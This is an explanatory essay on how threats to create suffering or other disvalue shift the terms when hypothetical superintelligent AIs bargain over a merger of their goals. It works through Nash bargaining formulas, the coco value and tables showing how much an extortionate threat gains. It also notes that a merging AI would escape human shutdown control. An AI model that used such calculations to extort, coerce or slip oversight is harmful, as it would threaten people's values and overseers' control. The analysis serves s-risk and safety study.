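# Threats to create disvalue in bargaining between superintelligent AIs

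## Background: how two AIs could merge their goals, and where threats enter

A merger, or value handshake, is an agreement in which two AIs hand their resources to one agent that pursues a combination of their goals. Writers on AI have proposed mergers as a way for two superintelligent AIs, systems far more capable than any human, to settle a conflict without fighting. No AI today can merge with another in this way. The theory behind the idea is older and comes mostly from economics, particularly bargaining theory, which is about how parties divide what they can gain by cooperating.

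The terms of a merger depend on what each side would get if the talks failed, so each side has a reason to make failure look worse for the other. An AI that wants to prevent suffering might face one that is indifferent to suffering and threatens to cause it unless given a larger say in the merged goal. Anyone judging or designing a merger needs a way to tell such threats from ordinary hard bargaining.

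### Two AIs dividing resources

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a higher number the more the agent wants it. A gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. Doubling all of an agent's utilities changes none of its choices, so the scale is arbitrary and two agents' utilities have no common unit.

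Suppose one AI's utility is the number of paperclips made, and another's is the number of thumbtacks. Together they can reach 100 units of matter, each of which can make one paperclip or one thumbtack. If they make 40 of each, 20 units go unused, so one AI could get more without the other getting less. Once they use all 100 units, neither can gain unless the other loses. These outcomes form the Pareto frontier, which in this example is the straight line of all splits that add up to 100.

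The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Suppose the two AIs would then fight, the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, and the war would destroy 40 of the 100 units. The winner takes the remaining 60, so the paperclip AI expects 36 and the thumbtack AI 24. Both prefer to fighting any split that gives the paperclip AI more than 36 and the thumbtack AI more than 24. Many splits do this, so the AIs have to bargain over which one to choose.

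### Merging instead of fighting

The paperclips and thumbtacks example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose account of the idea appears in the *Values handshakes* entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate. Alexander lists ways war can hurt even the stronger side: it might lose completely, use up resources on weapons, win but be left too weak to survive an attack by a third party, or suffer whatever destruction the losing superintelligence causes before its defeat. If both AIs can predict how the war would go, they can skip it and base an agreement on the odds. At 60–40 odds, both would replace themselves with a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

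A treaty that split the territory would also avoid the war, but a merger does better when some resources are more useful for one AI's goal and some for the other's. Suppose 50 of the 100 units can each make one paperclip or half a thumbtack, and the other 50 can each make half a paperclip or one thumbtack. If the AIs split each kind evenly, one makes 37.5 paperclips and the other makes 37.5 thumbtacks. A successor that cares about both would put every unit to its better use and make 50 of each.

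Two AIs could cooperate by trading or by merging. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared this choice with the one two companies face. Companies that trade spend resources on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm serve their own ends. Two AIs could avoid agency costs too by building a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions and transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might end up as a single agent for this reason.

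Each AI would have to check during construction that the successor will optimise the agreed function. Dai considered this much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. That is plausible for the successor's goal, but each AI must also know that the other has handed over everything and kept no hidden reserve. They might build the successor at a jointly monitored site and hand over assets in small steps, so that cheating at any stage gains little. They also need evidence about each other's strength and goals, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength and misstate its goals. An AI with a secret military advantage may lose that advantage by proving it exists. The other side could promise a better share if an agreed test confirms the claim, but that promise would also have to be binding.

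The handover matters because a forecast of the war isn't binding. If the two AIs rolled a die with 60–40 odds instead of fighting, the loser would still have its weapons and could start the war anyway. After a merger, neither has anything left to fight with. AIs under human control are at a disadvantage here, though. A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that an AI that lets humans shut down or change it and its successors seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't.

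Real AIs may have no clean utility function, because they are neural networks whose preferences can be inconsistent or too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate. Two such AIs could still negotiate a successor whose values are a compromise, and the terms would still depend on what each expected if the talks failed. But nobody could calculate those terms as precisely as in the examples here.

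### What the weights do

The merged agent maximises *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two parties' utilities and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the merged weights. This form goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates his result that an agent serving two parties with the same beliefs reaches the Pareto frontier by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

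A goal's weight in a merger is different from its share of the outcome. In the first example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't produce a 60–40 mix. Each unit adds 0.6 to the successor's goal if it becomes a paperclip and 0.4 if it becomes a thumbtack, so the successor makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. With equal weights, every split is equally good. To reach a chosen point on a straight frontier, the parties need something more than weights, such as a lottery with a 60% chance that the successor cares only about paperclips. In the example with two kinds of matter, any paperclip weight between one third and two thirds leads to the same 50 of each. A reader can therefore learn little from the weights in a merger proposal until someone works out which outcomes they lead to.

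Fixed weights also fail when the parties disagree about facts. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from splitting it equally. A robot that applies the same weights whatever colour it sees cannot follow this policy. It has to give more weight to the party whose prediction comes true, which amounts to settling a bet between them. Two AIs that have pooled their evidence and agree on the odds don't need to shift the weights in this way.

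### Nash's solution

None of this picks a point on the frontier. The mathematician John Nash offered a rule for doing so: Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only one settlement meets them. No available alternative may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetrical, the parties gain equally. And if some options that they wouldn't have chosen drop out, the choice stays the same. Since the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, it must not affect the result either. The settlement that remains is the one that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

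(*U*₁ − *d*₁) × (*U*₂ − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the parties get without a deal.

With a disagreement point of 36 for the paperclip AI and 24 for the thumbtack AI, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 20, so they end up with 56 and 44. Nash's rule gives each AI half of the 40 units that peace saves, whereas Alexander's 60–40 split divides them by strength and gives the stronger AI 24.

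Nash's example shows how the rule translates into weights on each party's utilities. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They value the objects differently and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything but the box and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. A merged agent would make the same allocation if it multiplied Bill's utilities by 5 and Jack's by 12, then gave each object to whoever had the higher weighted utility for it. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the weighted utilities are 50 and 12 and Bill gets it. Jack gets the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, because his weighted utility is 12 and Bill's is 10.

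The numbers are swapped because, at the point where the product peaks, a small shift that reduces one party's gain by 1% can increase the other's by at most 1%. Weights inversely proportional to the gains match this rate of exchange. A party with a great deal to gain from agreement, measured on its own scale, therefore gets a low weight. This gives each party a reason to make threats, since worsening what the other side would suffer without a deal increases that side's gain from agreeing and so lowers its weight.

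Nash's 1950 solution doesn't cover that case. It applies only when neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent, so even the war in the example fits only if both sides treat its result as given. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

### What counts as a threat

So far, the worst result for either AI is zero, because the paperclip AI doesn't mind thumbtacks. This changes if one of them wants to prevent suffering. That AI would see suffering as disvalue, meaning an outcome that it ranks below nothing happening at all and would give something up to prevent. Superintelligent AIs might cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and the risk of this is called an s-risk.

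A threat is a conditional announcement of harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause except to win a concession. The target is the party whose values the harm would damage. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He observed that someone who promises to fight if attacked is only communicating incentives that already exist. He distinguished this from a threat, in which someone seeks to gain by announcing an act that would hurt both sides and that they have no incentive to carry out, before the event or after.

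In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) turned this distinction into a test. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had nobody been able to make the threat. If the act would have happened anyway, the announcement is a warning. Suppose an AI plans to build factories on a site that another AI treasures, and would do so even if the two never communicated. Telling the other AI about the plan helps it, because it can then offer something in return for building elsewhere, and both may end up better off. Preventing a warning harms both parties, whereas the target of a contrived threat is better off if the threat is prevented.

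Elhauge's test does not depend on how a threat is worded or whether it is credible. An AI might rewrite itself so that it really would carry out the harm, and then truthfully say that it was only describing its preferences. Under the test, this still counts as a threat if the AI would not have made the change without the prospect of using it as one.

A fight is not a threat either when one side prefers it to the merger on offer. If the paperclip AI expects 36 units from war and the merger would give it 30, it will fight even if it has no hope of a better offer. It will only accept a merger that gives it at least 36.

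Walking away from a deal is harder to classify. A thumbtack AI that turns down 40 units and falls back on 24 also hurts itself, presumably in the hope of better terms, so a crude reading of the test would count its refusal as a threat. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes walking away from extortion by where the other party ends up. Traders constantly threaten to leave, and if they do, the other side is back at the default, the outcome without a deal. Extortion leaves a target that resists worse off than the default, and the target would prefer that the other side couldn't make credible threats. The harm in a threat is therefore measured from the disagreement point that would hold if neither side could make threats.

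The parties can dispute that point, as in the post's example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets thought it normal for a country to station missiles with its allies, as the United States did in Turkey. The two AIs could disagree in the same way. Without talks, they might guard their borders instead of fighting, which would use up 10 units and leave each with 45. Nash's rule would then give them 50 each. The paperclip AI can get 56 only by insisting that war is the default, and since war would leave it with 36 units instead of 45, announcing that it will fight is itself a threat.

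## Calculating what a threat adds to the threatener's share

If the paperclip AI can make war the default instead of guarded borders, its share of the 100 units rises from 50 to 56. Compared with guarding the borders, war would cost the paperclip AI 9 units and the thumbtack AI 21. The difference between these losses is 12 units, and the paperclip AI gains half of that. This calculation follows from the theory of threats in Nash's 1953 paper, and it works for any threat on a straight Pareto frontier, as long as the target has something left to concede.

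### The order of moves

In Nash's 1953 game, the parties create the disagreement point, which was given in his earlier theory. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. Then they bargain, knowing each other's threats. If they agree, they carry out the agreement instead of the threats. If they don't, they carry out both threats, and the resulting pair of utilities is the disagreement point. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions*, divides bargaining under threat into the same three stages: the threat, the attempt to agree, and enforcement if the attempt fails.

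Nash modelled bargaining as a single round in which both parties name the utility they want, and each gets what it asked for if the two demands are compatible. This leaves many stable outcomes, because once two demands exactly use up what is available, a party that asked for more would lose the deal and a party that asked for less would simply get less. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes how Nash narrowed these outcomes down. He supposed that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so that asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of failure. As this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, only Nash's 1950 solution remains.

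Before choosing a threat, each party can therefore calculate the settlement that any pair of threats would lead to. All these settlements lie on the frontier, so a change of threat that helps one party must hurt the other. Nash showed that such a contest has a definite solution. Each side has a best threat, which may be a random choice among several, and it guarantees that side at least a certain result whatever the other threatens.

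Nash assumed an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts, because carrying out a threat will in general "not be something A would want to do, just of itself", where A is the threatener. Two superintelligent AIs have no umpire, so Nash's results apply to them only if each can make a commitment, a step that binds it to a later action and that the other can verify.

### The gain on a straight frontier

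Suppose two AIs are dividing resources that both can use equally well. Scale each AI's utility so that 0 means it gets none of the resources and 1 means it gets all of them. On the frontier the two utilities then add up to 1. If the disagreement point is (*d*₁, *d*₂), Nash's solution maximises

(*U*₁ − *d*₁) × (1 − *U*₁ − *d*₂)

The two factors are the parties' gains from agreeing, and they always add up to 1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. So each party gains half of that sum, and the first party ends up with

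*U*₁ = *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = 1/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) points out that this result depends only on the difference between the two utilities at the disagreement point, not on their level. A disagreement point of (−5, −5) leads to the same equal split as (0, 0). The first party therefore wants a threat that makes *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible, and the second wants one that makes it as small as possible. Each is willing to harm itself if doing so harms the other more.

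Now suppose that without threats both parties would get 0 if the talks failed, so they would split the resources equally. One of them commits to a threat that would cost it *c* to carry out and would harm the target by *h*. The disagreement point moves to (−*c*, −*h*), and the threatener's share becomes

1/2 + (*h* − *c*)/2

The threat raises the threatener's share by (*h* − *c*)/2, where *h* is the harm to the target if the threat is carried out and *c* is the threatener's own loss from carrying it out. Both are on the scale where all the resources are worth 1, so *h* = 0.6 means a harm as bad for the target as losing 60% of the resources. If *c* is 0.02, the threatener gains 0.58/2 = 0.29, and the split moves from 0.50/0.50 to 0.79/0.21. Each side is then 0.81 better off than if the talks had failed (0.79 + 0.02 for the threatener and 0.21 + 0.60 for the target). Nash's rule still divides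 the benefit of agreeing equally, but the threat has changed the outcome from which that benefit is measured.

The same formula gives these splits for other threats:

| Harm to target (*h*) | Cost to threatener (*c*) | Threatener's share | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
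| 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A threatener that could commit to any one of these threats would pick the last. If that were unavailable, it would prefer a threat that would make the target lose 0.60 and itself lose 0.02 to one that would make the target lose 0.80 and itself lose 0.30, even though the second would do more damage. A threat lowers the threatener's share if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target.

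Once *h* − *c* reaches 1, the threatener takes all the resources, so threatening greater harm can't increase its share.

A threatener could hardly gain this much if the worst it could do were to leave the target with nothing. With guarded borders, the thumbtack AI has 45 units to fall back on. If it cares only about thumbtacks, a rival can take away at most those 45 units, so even a threat the rival could carry out at no loss to itself gains at most 22.5. To take all 100 units, the rival would have to push the thumbtack AI's utility down to −55, but that utility can't go below zero. If an AI wants to prevent suffering, disvalue can push its utility far below zero, so the threatened harm can exceed the value of everything the two sides are dividing.

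### When both sides threaten

If both parties make threats, the first party's share is

1/2 + [(*h*₁ − *c*₁) − (*h*₂ − *c*₂)]/2

where *h*₁ and *c*₁ are the harm and cost of its own threat, and *h*₂ and *c*₂ those of the other's. Equal threats cancel. If each side commits to a harm of 0.6 at a cost of 0.02, they split the resources equally, as they would have done without any threats. But failure has become much worse. Each would now end up at −0.62, from its own cost and the other's harm, instead of at 0. A merger on equal terms may therefore rest on two very dangerous commitments, and someone who looked only at the terms would miss them.

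Even a small difference in how much failure would hurt each side changes the split. Wiens, in *Cooperative Two Person Generalized (Non-Zero) Sum Games*, gives the example of a couple choosing between a baseball game and the theatre. Going to the baseball game together is worth 1 to the man and 0 to the woman, and going to the theatre together is worth 0 to him and 1 to her. If each goes alone to their own favourite, he gets −0.6 and she gets −0.5. With this as the disagreement point, they should go to the baseball game 45% of the time and to the theatre 55% of the time. Because failure would hurt the woman 0.1 less, she gets half that difference, 0.05, more than she would from an even split.

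Wiens compares this with a more cautious disagreement point, in which each person plays safe by securing the best result they can guarantee alone. He can guarantee −0.035 and she can guarantee −0.105, which would give him 53.5% of the evenings. But if he plays safe, he will nearly always be at the theatre, so she can do better than playing safe by always going there. Wiens finds that the threats that are best against each other are the stubborn ones, in which each person goes alone to their favourite, and these bring the man's share back down to 45%.

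Her stubbornness is a threat in Schelling and Elhauge's sense, because she commits to the theatre only to influence the bargain. If he is at the baseball game anyway, she would rather join him and get 0 than sit alone in the theatre and get −0.5.

### Ending up worse off than without talks

Being able to bargain can leave the target worse off than if no one could make deals or commitments. A small game that Kohlberg and Neyman use for another purpose illustrates this. Player 1 can play along or spoil the game, and spoiling gives both players 0. If Player 1 plays along, Player 2 can take 5 and leave Player 1 with 1, or take 4 and leave Player 1 with 2. Without deals or commitments, Player 2 takes 5, and Player 1 plays along because 1 is better than 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

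Now suppose the players can make binding deals and threats, and Player 1 commits to spoiling the game unless they reach a deal. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and they split the available 6 units equally, getting 3 each. Compared with the equilibrium, carrying out the threat would take 1 unit from Player 1 and 5 from Player 2, so Player 1 gains (5 − 1)/2 = 2 units by making it. Player 2 gets 3 instead of 5 but still does better to accept, since refusing would leave it with nothing.

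Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents that cannot communicate, makes the general point that Nash's solution can leave a party below its equilibrium payoff if the disagreement point comes from threats. Someone judging a merger can therefore check whether the deal leaves one side with less than it would have had if nobody had negotiated or threatened. If it does, threats must have shaped the deal. In the example with guarded borders, the deal fails this check once *h* − *c* exceeds 10 units, because the target's share then falls below 45. Smaller threats also shift the split, but the deal still passes, so passing doesn't rule out the influence of threats.

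Kohlberg and Neyman also vary how much carrying out the threat hurts the threatener. When Player 1 loses one more unit by spoiling the game, the settlement moves from 3 each to 2.5 for Player 1 and 3.5 for Player 2, so each extra unit of loss takes half a unit off the threatener's share. An older method, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, uses what each player can guarantee alone. It assigns Player 1 a share of 3.5 in both versions, because the extra loss leaves both guarantees unchanged. Estimating bargaining power from these guarantees can therefore overrate threats that would badly hurt the threatener.

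### What a threat does to the merged weights

A frontier curves outward when resources suit one goal better than another, or when each goal benefits less and less from additional resources. Take a frontier on which the squares of the two utilities add up to 1:

*U*₁² + *U*₂² = 1

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), Nash's solution gives each party about 0.71. The gains are equal, so the merged weights are 50:50.

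Suppose that the first party commits to a threat that would cost it nothing and harm the other by 0.5, which moves the disagreement point to (0, −0.5). The solution now maximises *U*₁ × (*U*₂ + 0.5). Along the curve, this product peaks where

*U*₁² = *U*₂ × (*U*₂ + 0.5)

Replacing *U*₁² with 1 − *U*₂² and solving gives about 0.59 for the target and 0.81 for the threatener. The target gains 1.09 over the disagreement point, and the threatener gains 0.81. Weights are inversely proportional to gains, so the threatener's goal gets a weight of 1.09/(1.09 + 0.81), or about 58%, and the target's gets 42%.

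On the straight frontier, the same threat would have moved the split from 0.50/0.50 to 0.75/0.25. It gains less on the curve because the target gives up more utility for each unit the threatener receives as the split moves in the threatener's favor. The target gives up one unit at the equal split and about 1.36 at the new settlement. Increasing the threat slightly from there helps the threatener only if carrying it out would do at least 1.36 units of extra harm to the target for each extra unit the threatener loses. If the threatener could inflict the harm without any loss to itself, a harm of 1 would bring the weights to about 63:37, and a harm of 5 would bring them to 84:16 and leave the target with a utility of 0.19. No finite threat on this curve would give the threatener everything.

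When the frontier has a corner, a threat can change the weights without changing the outcome. In the earlier example with two kinds of matter, the corner is at 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks. If both AIs would get 0 without a deal, and the paperclip AI threatens to harm the thumbtack AI by up to 50 at no loss to itself, the weights change but the successor still makes 50 of each. A larger threat does change the outcome, and at a harm of 70 the settlement becomes 55 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. So the more two AIs gain by putting each resource to its better use, the larger a threat must be to increase the threatener's share.

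### Lotteries over weights

On a straight frontier, as in the first paperclip example, fixed unequal weights give one party everything. The parties can instead get expected utilities of 0.79 and 0.21 by agreeing to a lottery over the weights, in which the successor serves only the threatener's goal with 79% probability and only the target's with 21% probability. Without the threat, they would have tossed a fair coin. Since the threat changes the odds here, anyone checking the merger has to look at the lottery as well as the weights it can produce.

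The weights in the lottery needn't be extreme. On a straight frontier, any weight above one half gives a party all the resources, so a 79% chance of 51:49 and a 21% chance of 49:51 leads to the same division as extreme weights with the same odds. The milder weights are safer for an AI that wants to prevent suffering. If it loses at 51:49, the successor will still avoid suffering wherever this barely hinders the winner's goal, whereas a loss at extreme weights leaves the successor with no reason to avoid causing suffering as a side effect.

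Milder weights also waste less when the frontier isn't straight. With the two kinds of matter, a coin toss between a successor that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about thumbtacks produces either 75 paperclips or 75 thumbtacks. Each AI therefore expects 37.5 of the item it values, whereas a successor with equal weights makes 50 of each. Drawing separately for different parts of the resources doesn't solve the problem, because Treutlein proves that cooperating agents reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. A single draw should therefore set the weights for all the resources.

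The parties could also avoid the lottery by writing the split into the successor's instructions. Tesfatsion notes that firms, unions and governments seldom settle negotiations by tossing coins, and shows that they don't need to if, for any lottery between two deals, some definite deal is at least as good for both sides. Divisible resources meet this condition, since the paperclip AI values 79 units for certain as much as a 79% chance of 100. But the successor would then need a rule for dividing resources in addition to its weighted goal, and the two AIs would have to check that rule too.

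### The coco value

The straight-frontier result has a close counterpart in games with money. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) consider two players who can make binding agreements and pay each other, and who value money in proportion to its amount. They point out that the solutions several game theorists had proposed for games with threats all give the same answer in this setting. That answer is now known as the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

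To calculate it, they split a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value adds the best result in the cooperative part to the result of the competitive part when both play it as well as possible. The first player gets

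*s*/2 + δ/2

and the second gets *s*/2 − δ/2. Here *s* is the largest total the players can earn together, and δ is the largest lead over the second player that the first can guarantee. With *s* = 1 and δ = *h* − *c*, this is the same result as before.

Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors, who can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and if they choose the same place they share the customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first took the beach and the second took the airport, for $600 and $80. The cooperative part splits this total equally, giving each $340. In the competitive part both go to the beach, which puts the first vendor $200 ahead. Half of that, $100, is added to the first vendor's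 share and subtracted from the second's. The coco value is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, so the first pays the second $160 to take the airport.

This looks reasonable and involves no threat. The second vendor would go to the beach anyway, because $100 there is better than $80 at the airport, so announcing the move is only a warning by Elhauge's test.

The same formula rewards a player for having options that are useful only as threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) describes a player who acquires an option that is free to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option adds nothing to the best total, but it lowers the other player's position by $1,000 in the competitive part. The option's owner gets half of that, so they can demand $500 for leaving it unused.

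If the second hot-dog vendor had such an option, and it worked wherever the first vendor set up, the coco value would change from $440 and $240 to −$60 and $740, so the first vendor would hand over the whole day's profit and $60 more. With side payments, the threatener can keep gaining until the target has no money left, whereas on the straight frontier the gains stopped when the target had no resources left to concede.

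Diffractor objects that the rule encourages everyone to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes", to improve their bargaining terms rather than to inflict the harm. The post traces the problem to one of the five conditions from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value, namely that an extra option can never lower a player's value. Diffractor reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. If the threatener could do only the thing that hurts the target most relative to itself, a sensible target would settle for the coco value. If the threatener then regains its harmless options, it must still get at least as much, because extra options can't lower its value. This holds even though it could now easily refrain from hurting the target.

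Kalai and Kalai consider the condition natural for an arbitrator, who should at least not punish players for revealing what they can do. Diffractor replies with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could insist that they take turns swerving, so the extra option lowers the driver's value. Diffractor would pay someone who was locked into doing harm by chance, but not someone who could have done something else. A rule that rewards threats less would therefore have to drop the condition.

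A threat can affect a merger without being announced if each side knows what the other can do. In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one participant worried that a merger based on strength would lead to an arms race. Another answered that the AIs would include the predicted losses from a war in their bargaining and would not need to race. If the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, "the merged AI will prioritize paperclips more". If such a button would cut the thumbtack AI's fallback with guarded borders from 45 units to 22.5, the split in the merger would move from 50/50 to about 61/39.

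That answer applies when both AIs already have buttons. If they don't, each has a reason to build one before the talks. Suppose building a button uses up 5 units. If only the paperclip AI builds one, it ends up with about 56 units, net of those 5, and the thumbtack AI gets about 39. The thumbtack AI does better if it builds one too, because the two buttons then cancel out and each AI gets 45 units. If neither had built a button, each would have gotten 50.

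## Estimating what a threat costs and whose values are exposed

An AI that builds a button before the talks pays for it even if nobody ever presses it. The *c* in (*h* − *c*)/2 is different, because the threatener loses it only by carrying out the threat. A unit of *c* therefore lowers the threatener's share by only half a unit, while a unit already spent is gone with or without a deal. If *p* is everything the threatener spends or forfeits just by making the threat, its net gain is

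(*h* − *c*)/2 − *p*

An estimate of what a threat costs therefore has to cover when the threatener pays as well as how much.

### What the threatener pays

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann imagines two people who own $10,000 each. One has a button that would destroy all of the other's money and $500 of their own, and demands $1,000 not to press it. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, calculates that the threatener could gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2. The target would lose $1,000 by paying, but would save the other $9,000, a ratio of about 0.11. Pressing the button would take 20 times as much from the target as from the threatener. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the threatener can gain more than it can lose, the target loses less by paying than it saves, and the harm to the target exceeds the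 cost to the threatener.

These rules of thumb take the size of the demand as given. Under Nash's rule, the demand would be (*h* − *c*)/2, or $4,750 here, and all of Baumann's conditions would hold whenever the harm is more than three times the cost. This gives a rough threshold for judging the costs below.

A threatener that carries out its threat loses whatever it would otherwise have made with the resources it uses. If the paperclip AI has 45 units to fall back on and would divert 5 of them to carrying out its threat, it loses those 5 units.

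The threatener has to keep the resources needed to carry out the threat available during the talks. If a deal frees those resources, the cost is only what they would have produced in the meantime. For equipment with no other use, the estimate should be what it cost to build minus what the threatener could recover from it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that high preparation costs make extortion less attractive but could also lead threateners to make larger threats and demands.

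Suppose the target can retaliate with its own button, which would destroy $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's. If the target is certain to press it, carrying out the original threat costs the threatener $2,500 and the target $11,000. The harm to the target is now only 4.4 times the cost to the threatener, and a threatener demanding $1,000 risks more than it could gain. But under Nash's rule the demand falls only from $4,750 to $4,250, because retaliating also hurts the target. The target might not retaliate, since by then the harm is done and pressing the button only costs it more, so an estimate should multiply the damage from retaliation by the probability that it would happen.

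Third parties may stop trading with a threatener or punish it. Suppose the paperclip AI's trade with other AIs is worth 20 units, and there is an even chance that they would end it, so the expected loss is 10 units. This lowers the paperclip AI's share by 5 units if they would react only to an executed threat, and by 10 if they would react to the threat itself. *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that the law is plausibly the main thing preventing extortion today. Laws against extortion generally punish the demand even if nobody carries out the threat. Two superintelligent AIs with no court above them would face such penalties only if others were strong enough to impose them.

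The others protect even unusual values if they object to extortion itself, but if they object only to a particular harm, they may ignore a threat against values that few of them share.

Making a threat shows that the threatener is uncooperative, so it may lose later deals. Carrying out the threat makes its next one more credible, and others may fear it as they fear the mafia. Baumann expects these reputational effects to be bad for threateners overall in most cases but calls this far from clear. Estimating the overall effect requires knowing how many later encounters the threatener expects and how much its record would change the terms of each.

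Since reputation can raise or lower *c*, it may even be negative, and the target may not know its sign. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, assumes that only the threatener knows it. A target that stands to lose $10,000 should pay $1,000 if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat. In the bargaining version, Baumann multiplies the concession by the threat's credibility, a number between 0 and 1. At a credibility of one half, the demand of $4,750 falls to $2,375.

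If two AIs are going to merge and the merged agent will have nobody left to deal with, neither AI has a reputation that a threat could damage.

### Which goals are exposed

An AI that values only paperclips can lose at most its fallback of 45 units. An AI that also cares about suffering can lose more, but its utility function may still have a floor. If the floor is −20, the AI can lose up to 65 units, and a threat can shift the split by at most 32.5 units, even if carrying it out would not hurt the threatener. If there is no floor, the threatener can take everything being split.

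However, a lower bound on utility doesn't make an agent safe. A comment on the forum post *Change utility, reduce extortion* points out that a rival could let the agent's utility rise very high and then threaten to take it all away. A bounded agent can lose at most the difference between its current utility and its lower bound, so its exposure grows as it prospers. But taking away what an agent has usually requires getting past its defences, while creating disvalue may require only resources the rival already controls.

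Nor is every agent without a lower bound easy to threaten. Much depends on how cheaply a rival can produce disvalue. Let *k* be the number of units that the target would give up to prevent the disvalue that one unit of resources can produce. If the threatener would divert *x* units to carrying out its threat, then *h* = *kx* and *c* = *x*, and before other costs it gains

*x*(*k* − 1)/2

The table shows what the paperclip AI gains by threatening to divert 5 of its 45 units, starting from an equal split of 100.

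| Units the target would give up to prevent the disvalue from one unit (*k*) | Harm to target | Threatener's share | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48.75 | 51.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| 11 | 55 | 75 | 25 |
| 21 | 105 | 100 | 0 |

If making bads takes as many resources as making goods, the threatener gains nothing from the threat, even against an agent whose utility has no lower bound. At *k* = 21, the paperclip AI needs a ninth of its fallback resources to win everything.

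Nobody knows what *k* would be for the values that real AIs might hold, but several common moral views imply a high number. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could still reach a very good future by trading, describes several. Some give suffering more weight than happiness. Others limit how much total good there can be but not how much total bad, and count the two separately, so that more of one can't make up for the other. An agent with values of this second kind gets little from extra resources once it is near the limit, so it would give up many of them to prevent a modest amount of disvalue. Even an agent that weighs goods and bads equally is exposed to threats if some bads take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would compensate for them.

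### Why compassionate agents are easier to threaten

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Bob can't make the same threat back, because Alice doesn't mind what happens to the animals. He has to threaten something she does mind losing, and if she is like the paperclip AI, she can't lose more than she has. Suppose the paperclip AI threatens a harm of 65 units and would lose 5 units itself by carrying it out. If the target makes no threat back, the split moves from 50/50 to 80/20 in the paperclip AI's favor. If the target commits to destroying 35 of the paperclip AI's units, and would lose 5 of its own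 by doing so, the split is 65/35. The target recovers half of what it had lost, but if the talks fail, both will carry out their threats.

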